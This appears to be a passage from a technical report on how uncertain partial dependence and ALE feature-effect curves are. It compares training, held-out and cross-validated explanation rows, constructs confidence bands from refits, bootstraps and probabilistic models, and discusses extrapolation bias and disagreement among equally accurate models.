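The estimation variance for training rows comes from new samples of 1,250 rows, not from the training rows. It therefore includes the benefit of a larger sample but not the effect of using the same rows to fit the model and compute the curve. The total comes from curves on the actual training rows, so any such effect appears in the model variance column.

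For partial dependence (PD), most of the variance comes from differences between models, so a larger explanation sample can remove very little of it. Cross-validation reduces both estimation variance and model variance. Its estimation variance is about a fifth of that for held-out rows, because it uses five separate sets of 250 rows. Its model variance falls by more than half, even though any two of the five models share 750 of their 1,000 training rows.

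Averaging the curves of the five models would reduce the model variance to a fifth, from 0.097 to about 0.019, if the curves were independent, and would leave it unchanged if they were identical. The measured variance after averaging was 0.043, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the curves. For tuned XGBoost, the model variance fell only from 0.0241 to 0.0182, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Averaging removes a smaller share of the variance here because the tuned models produce largely similar curves.

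For ALE, more than half of the variance is estimation variance under every strategy, but the exact split between estimation and model variance is uncertain. The model variance for held-out rows is 3.5 times that for training rows, and training on 1,000 rows instead of 1,250 is unlikely to explain this difference. The model variance for cross-validation is also less than a fifth of that for held-out rows, which would require the five models' errors to be negatively correlated. Chance is a more likely explanation, because a variance estimated from 30 repetitions can easily be off by a quarter, and a quarter of 4.66 is about 1.2.

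These figures also matter when analysts compare a curve computed on training rows with one computed on held-out rows. With an overfitted XGBoost model, 1,000 training rows and 250 held-out rows, the two PD curves for X₁ would typically differ by about 0.14 by chance alone, and the two ALE curves by about 2. Even a large gap between the ALE curves would therefore be poor evidence of overfitting or of a difference between the two sets of rows.

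### Which model the curve describes

The strategies also produce curves of different models. With a held-out set, the curve describes a model trained on 80% of the data, which is not the model in use if the analyst later retrains on all the rows. Cross-validation averages the curves of five such models. This average approximates the learner-PD, so it suits a scientist who wants a stable estimate of the relationship in the data. It does not suit an auditor examining one particular model, because averaging could smooth away the irregularity the auditor is looking for.

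The best data for an auditor to compute the curve on are new rows, with or without outcomes, because they are independent of the model. If no such rows exist, the simulation results support using the training rows rather than a small held-out set, particularly for ALE.

Heiß and colleagues similarly consider training rows safe and often preferable, and cross-validation a robust alternative when a model may be overfitted. They add that analysts would normally detect badly overfitted models through performance tests and reject them. Cross-validation therefore helps most with models that ideally nobody would interpret, although performance tests do not detect all of them.

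### How far the results extend

The simulation covered only two types of model and at most seven features. With hundreds of features and few rows, a model can memorise individual cases much more easily, so the bias from training rows might be larger. Noise also accounted for only 4% of the outcome's variance. If it accounted for half, an overfitted model would have more noise to memorise.

In every experiment, the training and explanation rows came from the same population, so the results do not apply to a hospital that uses its own patients' records to explain a model trained on data from elsewhere. The rows were also independent of one another. If the same patient appears in several rows, a random split can place some of them in the training set and others in the held-out set, so the held-out rows are not independent of the model.

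Heiß and colleagues leave a formal theory of cross-validated curves to future work. The closest results concern dose-response curves, which give the average outcome at each dose of a treatment. One part of the estimator in *Debiased inference for proximal dose-response function* (2026) has the same form as cross-validated PD. It sets the dose to a given value in every row of a held-out fold and averages the output of a function fitted to the other folds. Because the folds are separate, the proofs do not need to restrict how complex the fitted functions can be. But the estimator also uses the observed outcomes to correct errors in the fitted function. Ordinary PD and ALE curves lack this correction, so the paper's guarantees do not apply to them.

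## What do confidence bands around a curve cover?

A confidence band is a shaded strip around a curve. At each feature value, its edges are the ends of a confidence interval, and 95% intervals should contain their target in 95% of repeated experiments. For a feature-effect curve, the target can be the model effect, the algorithm's average curve or the true effect. A band that covers one of these targets 95% of the time can miss another most of the time.

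The width of a band depends on what the analyst varies when constructing it. Varying only the rows used to compute the curve gives a band that includes estimation variance, and varying only the model gives one that includes model variance. Refitting the model on resampled data and computing each curve on different rows gives a band that includes both. None of these bands includes model bias, because an error shared by all of an algorithm's models does not make them differ.

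The earlier example with three equal error components shows how much this matters. At x₁ = 2, the true effect was 2 and the algorithm's average curve was 1.8. The model variance was 0.04, as was the estimation variance with 100 explanation rows. Suppose that an analyst knows these variances and extends an interval 1.96 standard deviations on either side of one model's plotted value. With normally distributed errors, the coverage is:

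| Variance in the interval | Explanation rows | Half-width | Covers the algorithm's average | Covers the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation only | 100 | 0.39 | 83% | 73% |
| Estimation only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 15% | 9% |
| Model only | 100 | 0.39 | 83% | 73% |
| Model only | 10,000 | 0.39 | 95% | 83% |
| Both | 100 | 0.55 | 95% | 89% |
| Both | 10,000 | 0.39 | 95% | 83% |

The interval with only estimation variance covers the fixed model's own curve 95% of the time with either number of rows. Its coverage of the true effect falls with more rows, because the interval narrows around the model's value instead of the true one. Including both variances raises coverage of the true effect, but the bias of −0.2 still keeps it below 95%. If the analyst averages ten models from independent training samples and uses 10,000 explanation rows, the half-width falls to 0.13 and the interval covers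 the true effect only 15% of the time.

### Bands for one fixed model

For a fixed model, Molnar and colleagues multiply the standard error of the PD curve by a quantile of the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This quantile is larger than 1.96 because the standard error is an estimate. In the four-row example, the plotted value is 2.3 and the standard error is 1.26. The quantile for three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the interval runs from −1.7 to 6.3. With 100 rows, the quantile is only 1.98.

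The data-only bootstrap is another way to obtain such a band. The analyst keeps the model, draws n rows from the explanation data with replacement, and recomputes the curve. The analyst repeats this at least 100 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results at each feature value. For PD, this approximates the standard-error formula by simulation. The bootstrap variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance from the formula, so the standard error would be 1.09 instead of 1.26 with four rows, but almost identical with 100.

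Each bootstrap resample has its own quantiles, so ALE curves computed from those quantiles would use different intervals and could not be averaged point by point. Okoli therefore sets the intervals once, from the full data set, and uses them for every resample. Intervals that contain a single row remain a problem, because that row shows the same change in prediction in every resample that includes it. The bootstrap cannot measure how much other cases in the interval would differ.

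### Bands from probabilistic models

Some models estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. A Gaussian process, for example, gives a mean prediction for each case, a variance that describes how uncertain that prediction is, and covariances that describe how closely the errors of different predictions are related. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) uses these estimates to draw bands around PD curves.

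Their application was tuning learning algorithms. Testing a combination of settings can take a lot of computation, so an optimiser fits a surrogate model, which predicts performance from the combinations tested so far, and uses it to choose the next one. A PD curve of the surrogate shows how performance depends on one setting. The optimiser mostly tests promising combinations and gathers little information about the rest, but the PD curve gives all of them equal weight. The bands are therefore wider where the curve depends on combinations that the optimiser has hardly tested.

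Let Kᵢⱼ(v) be the covariance between the predictions for rows i and j when the feature of interest equals v. The variance of the PD curve is then

(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ(v).

If two predictions each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. This calculation needs correct covariances, which depend on the analyst's choice of kernel, the function that specifies how strongly outcomes at different points are related. Moosbauer and colleagues also offer an approximation that averages only the variances and is less sensitive to a wrong kernel. In this example it gives 1, which is the largest value possible with these variances and would be exact if the two predictions were perfectly correlated.

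These bands leave out estimation variance. This does little harm in hyperparameter tuning, because Moosbauer and colleagues average over a uniform distribution of settings and can reduce the variance by drawing as many rows from it as computing time allows. A hospital with records of 200 patients cannot generate more rows to reduce it.

Some software draws a strip that extends one standard deviation of the individual curves above and below the PD curve. Moosbauer and colleagues distinguish their bands from this strip, which would be 2.3 ± 2.5 in the four-row example. The strip shows how much cases differ and does not narrow as the number of rows grows, so it is not a confidence band for the average.

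### Bands from refits

Refitting works with any learning algorithm. Molnar and colleagues build their band from the same m refits that they average to estimate the learner-PD. Each refit uses a new random split, such as 63.2% of the rows for training and the rest for computing the curve. At each feature value, the analyst calculates the variance S² among the m curves and multiplies it by 1/m + c. The square root of this product is the standard error, and multiplying it by a t quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom gives the half-width of the interval.

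If each refit uses new data, c is zero and the formula is the usual one for the variance of an average. With a single data set, the refits share rows, and c must compensate for the overlap. Molnar and colleagues use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio developed in *Inference for the Generalization Error* to compare the prediction errors of learning algorithms. It sets c to n₂/n₁, where n₁ is the number of training rows and n₂ the number of held-out rows.

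With 15 refits and a 63.2/36.8 split, 1/m is 0.067 and c is 0.58. Adding c raises the factor from 0.067 to 0.65 and makes the band about three times as wide.

The reason for such a large correction lies in the correlation between refits. *Inference for the Generalization Error* bases its analysis on a lemma about variables that all have the same variance and the same covariance with one another. Suppose each refit's curve has variance s² at a given feature value, and any two curves have correlation ρ. Then

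variance of the average = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m),

whereas the expected value of S² is s² · (1 − ρ). Errors that the curves have in common move all of them together, so they do not contribute to S². Dividing the variance of the average by the expected S² gives

1/m + ρ/(1 − ρ).

Nadeau and Bengio's correction is equivalent to assuming that ρ equals the held-out share of the data, here 0.368, because ρ/(1 − ρ) then equals n₂/n₁.

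These formulas also show why more refits cannot create more information. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m approaches zero but ρ remains, because every refit uses rows from the same data set. If that data set happens to contain unusually expensive large houses, a thousand refits will all tend to overstate the effect of living area. Without the correction, the band would still shrink towards zero width. The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval as a multiple of S:

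| Refits | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 13.22 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.46 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.53 |

Molnar and colleagues tried between 2 and 30 refits and recommend about 15. With fewer than 10, the bands were wide and the average curve was unstable, and above 20 the bands hardly narrowed. Coverage decreased as the number of refits grew.

The correction is only approximate, and a general exact one may not be possible. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, for prediction error, no universal unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validation result. Molnar and colleagues see promise in a method based on repeated nested cross-validation, but it can take up to 1,000 times as much computation.

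### How often refit bands cover their target

To measure coverage, Molnar and colleagues simulated a linear process, x₁ − x₂ plus noise, and a non-linear one with an interaction. They fitted linear models, single decision trees and random forests to 100 or 1,000 rows, with 15 refits each. For each refit, they drew the training rows by subsampling or bootstrapping. Subsampling takes 63.2% of the rows without replacement. Bootstrapping draws n rows with replacement from the n available, so on average it also includes 63.2% of the distinct rows. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times.

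For PD on the linear process with 1,000 rows, nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected | New data for each refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

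Results for the non-linear process were similar, and using 1,000 rows instead of 100 changed coverage very little. An uncorrected band from refits on one data set is therefore seriously misleading at either sample size, while a corrected band is usually still somewhat too narrow.

We can explain most of the remaining shortfall for the linear model. Its fitted curve behaves roughly like an average over the training rows. Two random subsamples that each contain 63.2% of the data share an average of 63.2% of their rows, so the correlation between their curves should be about 0.63. The appropriate c would then be 1.72 instead of 0.58. For bootstrap samples, a similar calculation gives a correlation of 0.5 and a c of 1. With normal errors, these values predict that coverage would rise from 0.32 to 0.78 under subsampling and from 0.40 to 0.88 under bootstrapping. Both predictions are within 0.02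 of the simulated results.

The assumed correlation of 0.37 would be correct if all the variation came from the held-out rows, because two random held-out sets share 36.8% of their rows. The correction therefore suits estimation variance better than model variance. Single trees come closer to 95%, probably because their refits differ more, since changing a few rows can change a tree's splits.

In this simulation, Molnar and colleagues checked whether the intervals contained the algorithm's average curve, computed from 10,000 separate runs, rather than the true effect. A random forest predicts averages of observed outcomes, so its curve tends to be too flat near the ends of a feature's range, even when the true effect is a straight line. The 0.87 is the share of intervals that contained the forest's average curve, including any such flattening. Near the ends of the range, coverage of the true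 line could be much lower.

Molnar and colleagues prefer bootstrapping when wider, more cautious intervals are acceptable, but repeated rows in bootstrap samples can cause technical problems. If the analyst tunes settings within each resample, copies of one row can end up in both the training and validation parts. Duplicates also caused numerical failures with Gaussian processes, so Molnar and colleagues used subsampling in a second experiment that included these models.

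### A comparison dominated by vertical shifts

The second experiment is the simulation mentioned earlier, in which all of the standard error from the explanation rows was vertical movement. It compared refit bands with the probabilistic bands of Moosbauer and colleagues. The true function was

f = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ + x₅,

with independent features between 0 and 1. Molnar and colleagues used 63.2% of the rows for training and computed the PD curves on the rest. The target this time was the true effect, and the linear model had the correct form, so bias was not an issue for it. The results for 95% bands were:

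| Model | Rows | Coverage, model-based | Coverage, refits | Width, model-based | Width, refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 200 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian process | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Linear model | 200 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Linear model | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The model-based bands for the linear model were far too narrow. With 200 rows, their average width was 0.15, and the standard error from the explanation rows alone was also 0.15. Molnar and colleagues conclude that analysts should not rely on model-based bands to include both sources of variance.

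This conclusion is correct for the uncentred curves in the experiment, but it may not hold for the shape of the effect. The fitted linear model gives the plotted curve

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x̄₂ + b₃x̄₃ + b₄x̄₄ + b₅x̄₅,

where the bars denote means over the explanation rows. The experiment evaluated the curve at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.5. Subtracting the curve's mean over this fixed grid leaves b₁ · (x₁ − 0.5), which does not depend on the explanation rows at all. Its only error is the error in b₁, and this is part of the model variance. Model-based bands recalculated for centred curves should therefore cover the centred true effect about 95% of the time.

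This is an inference from the design of the experiment, since Molnar and colleagues did not report a test with centred curves. The inference also requires centring the curves over a fixed grid. Centring on the explanation rows' own values of x₁ would give b₁ · (x₁ − x̄₁), and the random mean x̄₁ would shift the curve again.

Centring might reverse the ranking for the linear model. The refit bands performed well here because most of the variance came from held-out rows, and the correction is accurate in that case. After centring, only variance from the training rows would remain. By the calculation in the previous section, coverage with subsampling would then fall to about 0.78. The Gaussian process should also benefit from centring, but perhaps less, because it may have learned small interactions that are not in f.

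### Two bootstraps for 160 schools

Okoli uses data on 160 schools to compare the data-only bootstrap with a full-model bootstrap, which trains a new model on every resample. The outcome is a school's average mathematics score, which ranges from 4.2 to 19.7 with a median of 12.9. The features include the school's size, the average socioeconomic status of its students and the share of students on an academic track. Okoli also adds a feature of random numbers to see what an apparent effect looks like when there is no real one.

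The model was a generalised additive model, and Okoli drew 100 resamples for each bootstrap. The data-only bootstrap produced ALE curves much like the original ones, with wide bands only for socioeconomic status, whereas the bands from the full-model bootstrap were generally much wider. Okoli concludes that the data-only version greatly exaggerated the curves' reliability.

The type of model helps to explain why the contrast was so large. Okoli lists no interactions among the model's terms, and without interactions, a fixed model's ALE curve has no estimation variance except from empty intervals. The narrow bands therefore came largely from the additive form and would have appeared even if the model had learned only noise. Empty intervals may also explain the exception. The curve for socioeconomic status is steep at the low end, where its intervals contain only one or two schools, and a resample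 has a 37% chance of omitting any given school.

To decide which effects are meaningful, Okoli places a reference band around the median score that fully contains the curves of 95% of purely random features. An effect counts as statistically significant only where its confidence band does not overlap this reference band. With the full-model bootstrap, the random feature's confidence band overlapped the reference band over its entire range, as it should. The confidence band for socioeconomic status was clearly below the reference band for some of the poorest schools and above it for some of the richest, but overlapped it for most schools in between. It ran from 2.7 to 9.5 at the lowest status value, which only one school had, and from 13.1 to 14.9 at a value near the upper end.

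For a larger data set of diamond prices, Okoli uses only the data-only bootstrap, assuming that cross-validation has already shown the model to be sound. This is reasonable for auditing that model, but the bands still leave out model variance. Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts new cases, not how much its curve would change with a different training sample.

The same choice arises in other fields. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), which examines whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, distinguishes uncertainty with a fixed predictor from "end-to-end" uncertainty with a refitted one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) refits its estimators within each bootstrap resample because resampling finished predictions would understate the uncertainty.

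### Bootstrapping slopes

Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, applied a full-model bootstrap to the slope of the PD curve. Economists usually report effects as slopes, and for a linear regression the slope of the PD curve equals the regression coefficient. Slopes also don't need centring, because a vertical shift of the curve does not change them.

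For each resample, Cook and colleagues train a new model, compute its PD curve on the resampled rows and take the slope. They use the spread of these slopes as the standard error. Molnar and colleagues instead estimate the error of an average over refits, so their formula contains 1/m and needs a correction. The spread of individual bootstrap refits does not shrink with more refits. For a linear model, Molnar and colleagues' formula would give this same spread with many bootstrap refits and c = 1.

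Cook and colleagues compared bootstrap standard errors with those from known formulas, using 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. In a linear regression of log price, the standard error for living area was 0.00000945 by the usual formula and 0.00000928 by the bootstrap. For the number of fireplaces, it was 0.0060 by the formula and 0.0064 by the bootstrap. Across all nine features and interactions in their table, the bootstrap result was within about 12% of the formula. This confirms that the bootstrap works for a model simple enough to have a formula, but it is weaker evidence for random forests or neural networks.

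The method gave informative results for a support vector machine, which fits smooth curves. The estimated effect of living area was largest at about 2,000 square feet, where another 100 square feet raised the predicted price by 2.5%, and fell to almost nothing above 5,000 square feet. For lots larger than 15,000 square feet, the slope for lot size was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For tree-based models, the slopes jumped up and down so much that Cook and colleagues recommend plotting the PD curve itself instead.

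A band for one algorithm does not reflect its disagreement with other algorithms, because the bootstrap measures only how much that algorithm's own estimates vary. In these results, the linear regression and the support vector machine had nearly the same accuracy in cross-validation, with R² values of 0.837 and 0.839. But in the regression every additional square foot has the same percentage effect, whereas in the support vector machine it has almost none in very large houses. Where two bands do not overlap, at most one can contain the true effect.

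Work specifically on bands for PD and ALE has remained sparse since then. In their 2026 literature review, Heiß and colleagues name Apley, Molnar and colleagues, and Cook and colleagues as the works that consider these curves across several model fits.

### One feature value or the whole curve

The bands of Molnar and colleagues are pointwise, so the 95% applies to each feature value separately. The chance that the band contains the entire target curve can be much lower. If the errors at different feature values were independent, a pointwise 95% band would have a 77% chance of containing the whole curve for 5 values and a 36% chance for 20.

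Errors along a feature-effect curve are usually correlated, which reduces the gap between pointwise and whole-curve coverage. In an extreme case, the plotted curve is (0.9 + x̄₂) · x₁, and a single random number, x̄₂, determines the error everywhere. The intervals then either all contain the true values or all miss them, so whole-curve coverage is also 95%. Errors in an ALE curve for a model with several jumps are less correlated than this, since different rows determine the error at each jump.

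The difference matters for claims about shape. An analyst needs only the interval at age 50 to say that the effect is positive there, but needs a band that holds at many ages at once to say that the curve rises up to some age and then falls. The coverage of 0.87 for random forests is an average over single feature values, so it does not show how often the bands contained the whole curve.

A common way to construct a whole-curve band is to widen the pointwise one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) uses a bootstrap to obtain such "sup-t" bands for comparisons of forecasts. For a feature-effect curve, the same idea would work as follows:

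1. Produce many bootstrap curves, with a refit for each if the band should include model variance.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the curves at every grid value.
3. For each bootstrap curve, divide its distance from the central curve by that standard deviation, and record the largest result along the grid.
4. Find the value that 95% of these maxima do not exceed, and use it in place of 1.96.

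If the errors were normal and independent, the multiplier would be 2.57 for 5 grid values and 3.02 for 20. If they were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 1.96. The bootstrap estimates the multiplier that fits the correlations in the data. But a larger multiplier does not correct standard errors that are too small to begin with, as they are for uncorrected refits.

*Estimation and Uniform Inference in Sparse High-Dimensional Additive Models* (2020) tested whole-curve bands in simulations with 500 repetitions. A band counted as successful only if it contained the true function at every point between −2 and 2. Coverage was close to 95% or higher in most cases, although the bands had to be wider to cover a longer range. The method estimates one component of an additive function, so the result does not apply to PD curves of arbitrary black-box models.

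Some methods are designed to cover the whole curve of the true effect. *Debiased inference for a covariate-adjusted regression function* (2022) estimates the average expected outcome when one variable is set to a given value and the others keep their distribution, which is the true PD. Its band surrounds a bias-corrected estimate rather than the PD curve of a fitted model. *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment* (2026) extends this kind of band to treatments whose dose is only partly observed. It finds the multiplier by randomly weighting each row's estimated contribution to the curve. The guarantees in both papers apply as the sample grows, and the 2026 paper requires, among other things, a sufficiently smooth true curve and sufficiently accurate fitted functions.

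Assumptions about smoothness are hard to avoid. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* proves that, except under very restrictive assumptions, no band can be narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones while keeping its coverage for both. The width depends on the roughest function the analyst is willing to consider. The paper instead proposes covering a simpler function close to the true one. A refit band around an algorithm's average curve is a similar compromise, but nothing guarantees that the average curve is close to the true effect.

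## Which doubts do larger samples and confidence bands leave in place?

With enough explanation rows, the plotted curve is practically the model's own curve, and a band from refits shows how much that curve depends on the training sample. An analyst who has both can still be wrong about the data. All the refits may share a model bias, the average may hide opposite effects, and a different algorithm may fit equally well but give another curve. Some of the data may also be guesses filled in for missing values.

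### Predictions for cases that hardly exist

Partial dependence (PD) gives full weight to rare feature combinations, where model bias is often worst. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traced this problem to how different models extrapolate.

In one of their simulations, the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect. Both features ranged from 0 to 1, with a correlation of about 0.9, so almost no training case combined a high x₁ with a low x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the correct prediction is 1. A decision tree has no cases there, so it extends a leaf that may come from cases where both features are high, with outcomes near 1, or where both are low, with outcomes near 0. If half the trees in a random forest use each kind of leaf, the forest predicts about 0.5. Its predictions in that corner therefore depend on x₂, and the curves for x₂ suggest an effect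 that does not exist.

Neural networks trained on the same kind of data instead made predictions that varied more from one network to the next as the distance from the data increased. Linear regression had neither problem, because the slope of its PD curve is the fitted coefficient, whatever the correlation. But the true relationship in these simulations was also linear, and a straight line would extrapolate just as smoothly if it were wrong.

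In this report's terms, the forests' error at such points was mainly model bias, and the networks' was mainly model variance. A confidence band computed from refits can show the variance but not the bias.

Heiß and colleagues measured both errors in their Correlated setting, where the true function is x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁·x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. When x₁ = 2, x₂ is typically near 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. But PD at x₁ = 2 uses the x₂ values of the whole population, and about 83% of these are more than two such standard deviations from 1.8. One such value is x₂ = 0, where the correct prediction is 2. A tree has to make this prediction mostly from training cases with x₁ near 2, whose outcomes are about 7, and cases with x₂ near 0, whose outcomes are about 0.

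These are the errors for X₁ with held-out explanation rows:

| Model | Rows in total | PD bias | PD variance | PD mean squared error | ALE mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.54 | 0.012 | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Tuned XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Overfitted splines | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.229 | 0.225 | 0.002 |

For tuned XGBoost with 1,250 rows, squared bias made up 96% of the PD curve's error. A 95% interval based on the correct variance would extend 0.22 on either side of one model's curve. Where the bias is 0.54, the interval would contain the true effect less than 1% of the time.

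With eight times as many rows, the variance fell by two thirds but the bias fell by only about a fifth, so the bias went from 2.5 to 3.3 times the half-width of the interval. The overfitted spline models, by contrast, had little bias and a large variance.

### Why accumulated local effects are not a simple replacement

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these predictions because the method moves each row only to the edges of its own interval. For the three sets of models in the table, the PD curve's error was 6 to 130 times as large as the ALE curve's, but the two errors are measured against different true curves.

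This function's slope with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂. PD averages this slope over the whole population, where x₂ has a mean of zero, so its curve is a straight line with slope 1. ALE averages it among cases with a similar x₁, where the mean of x₂ is 0.9·x₁, so its curve has slope 1 + 0.9·x₁. The centred ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45·(x₁² − 1).

| x₁ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True PD, centred | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
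| True ALE, centred | −0.65 | −1 | −0.45 | 1 | 3.35 |

Between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, PD rises by 1 and ALE by 2.35. The PD figure is the average change if everyone in the population moved from 1 to 2. The ALE figure applies to cases that already have an x₁ in that range, most of which also have a high x₂. The ALE curve bends, although every individual curve is a straight line, because different cases determine its slope at different points. An analyst who needs the PD figure can't get it from ALE, however precise the ALE curve is.

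Another option, which Hooker and Mentch use in their plots, is to keep the individual curves but draw them as solid lines only where the feature value is plausible for that row. They note that this requires an estimate of which values are plausible, and they warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average could then show changes due to x₂ as effects of x₁.

### Judging curves by the predictions they allow

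An analyst can use held-out rows to test how well a set of curves describes a model. In a September 2026 study, Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a predictor. For a new case, they read the height of each feature's centred curve at that case's value, added the heights to an average level, and compared the sum with the model's prediction. They applied this test to four types of model on 13 real data sets and on simulated data.

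On the real data, PD curves reproduced 70% of the variance of the models' predictions and ALE curves 71%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Curves based on SHAP values reproduced 80%, doing better than PD by 0.096 in R² and leading on 12 of the 13 data sets. This advantage disappeared when the features were independent. In five simulated designs of that kind, SHAP was slightly worse than PD, by 0.005 in R², which fits the proof that PD curves form the best additive summary in that case.

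ALE did no better than PD on the real data, which is surprising because Apley designed ALE for dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without testing it, that avoiding unrealistic combinations of feature values helps ALE but interactions in the model hurt it.

Their study also offers a quick check for harmful dependence between features. The analyst multiplies each PD curve by a coefficient, chooses the coefficients that best reproduce the model's predictions, and measures how much the fit improves on held-out rows. If the features are independent, the best coefficients are all 1, so the fit should not improve. In simulations with independent features, the improvement was within 0.4% of zero for three of the four model types and slightly negative for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, it was 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but only 7% for boosted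 trees and 4% for random forests.

A plausible reason for the small gains is that a tree cannot predict outside the range of its leaf values, whereas a smooth function can reach extreme values away from the data. Selbæk and Hammer give this explanation too, again without testing it. The small gains don't mean that PD curves of tree models are close to the truth, because the test compares the curves with the model and so cannot detect the kind of bias that Heiß and colleagues found for XGBoost.

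The averages also leave out the worst case. On one data set, the PD curves of a support vector machine predicted the model's output far worse than a constant would have. This result dominated every average, so Selbæk and Hammer excluded the data set. They acknowledge that the exclusion removed evidence for their own argument about dependence.

### Opposite effects behind a flat curve

A PD curve can have no error of any kind and still mislead. Suppose the true function is

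f = 3·x₁ + x₃ if x₃ is positive, and f = −3·x₁ + x₃ otherwise,

where both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Half the cases have a slope of +3 and half have a slope of −3, so the true PD curve for x₁ is flat. With 500 explanation rows, the standard error of the centred curve at x₁ = 1 is about 0.13, and with 50,000 rows it is 0.013. The band closes in on zero, although no case has an effect of zero.

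Individual curves show the problem at once, as they did in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. They do not show which feature separates the two groups, and with several interactions the plot becomes a tangle. Herbinger and colleagues developed an algorithm called GADGET that searches for the groups and draws a separate regional curve for each. For PD it works as follows:

1. Centre every individual curve.
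2. Measure how far the curves lie from their average, by summing the squared distances over all rows and grid values.
3. Try splitting the rows in two at many values of every candidate feature, and repeat the measurement within each part.
4. Keep the split that leaves the smallest total, and continue within each part until further splits bring little improvement.

They tested GADGET with a neural network trained on 500 noisy rows from the function above. The PD curve for x₁ was almost horizontal. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, close to the correct value of 0, and the two regional curves had slopes of about 2.9 in opposite directions. This one split removed almost 99% of the variation in shape.

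Herbinger and colleagues, for example, trained a support vector machine to reproduce the risk categories that COMPAS, a commercial criminal-justice tool, had assigned to 3,373 defendants. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The ethnic difference was larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few than for the other two groups, where it was small.

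Regional curves have the same weaknesses as the curves they are based on. When x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9, the PD version of GADGET split first on the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs with neural networks, while the ALE version always split on the right one. At this correlation, the true ALE curve for x₁ is roughly V-shaped instead of flat, because cases with a high x₁ nearly always have a positive x₃ and a slope of +3, while cases with a low x₁ have a slope of −3. The curve therefore shows that x₁ matters, but a reader could easily conclude that the effect is U-shaped in each case.

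The model may also have learned interactions that are not in the data-generating process, as the overfitted XGBoost models did. Herbinger and colleagues screen for these by shuffling the outcomes among the rows, refitting the model and measuring how much the individual curves differ in shape. A feature qualifies for splitting only if its curves differ more in the original model than in, say, 95% of the refitted models. In one simulation, x₁ interacted with x₂, and x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂. GADGET split on all three features without the screening, but only on x₁ and x₂ with it.

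### Accurate models that disagree

Algorithms that predict about equally well can produce different curves, as the linear regression and the support vector machine did for house prices in Ames. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) measured the disagreement on 35 regression data sets. For each data set, an automated system trained up to 22 models on the same training rows, including boosted trees, random forests and combinations of models. The researchers kept every model whose test error was within 5% of the lowest and averaged their PD curves. They then resampled the models, not the rows, to get a 95% interval for the average, and recorded how much of the best model's curve lay inside it.

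On six data sets, only one model qualified. On 15 of the other 29, the interval contained less than 70% of the best model's curve. Coverage also tended to be lower where a larger share of the models qualified, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Cavus and colleagues conclude that greater diversity among good models makes explanations less certain.

Part of this pattern follows from how the interval is calculated. Adding models narrows an interval for an average but doesn't bring any single model closer to that average. If the best model were an ordinary member of the set and the curves were normally distributed, the interval would contain about 62% of its curve with 5 models and 34% with 20. With two or three models, the interval stretches from the lowest curve to the highest, so it always contains the best model's curve. Low coverage is therefore weak evidence that the best model is unusual.

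On a data set of forest fires, 21 of 22 models came within 5% of the lowest error. The best model's curve for temperature fell slightly, but the average curve rose clearly. The interval contained 30% of the best model's curve, about what the calculation predicts for any model in a set of 21. The curves' opposite directions are more worrying for an analyst than this coverage, because predictive accuracy gives hardly any reason to prefer one curve.

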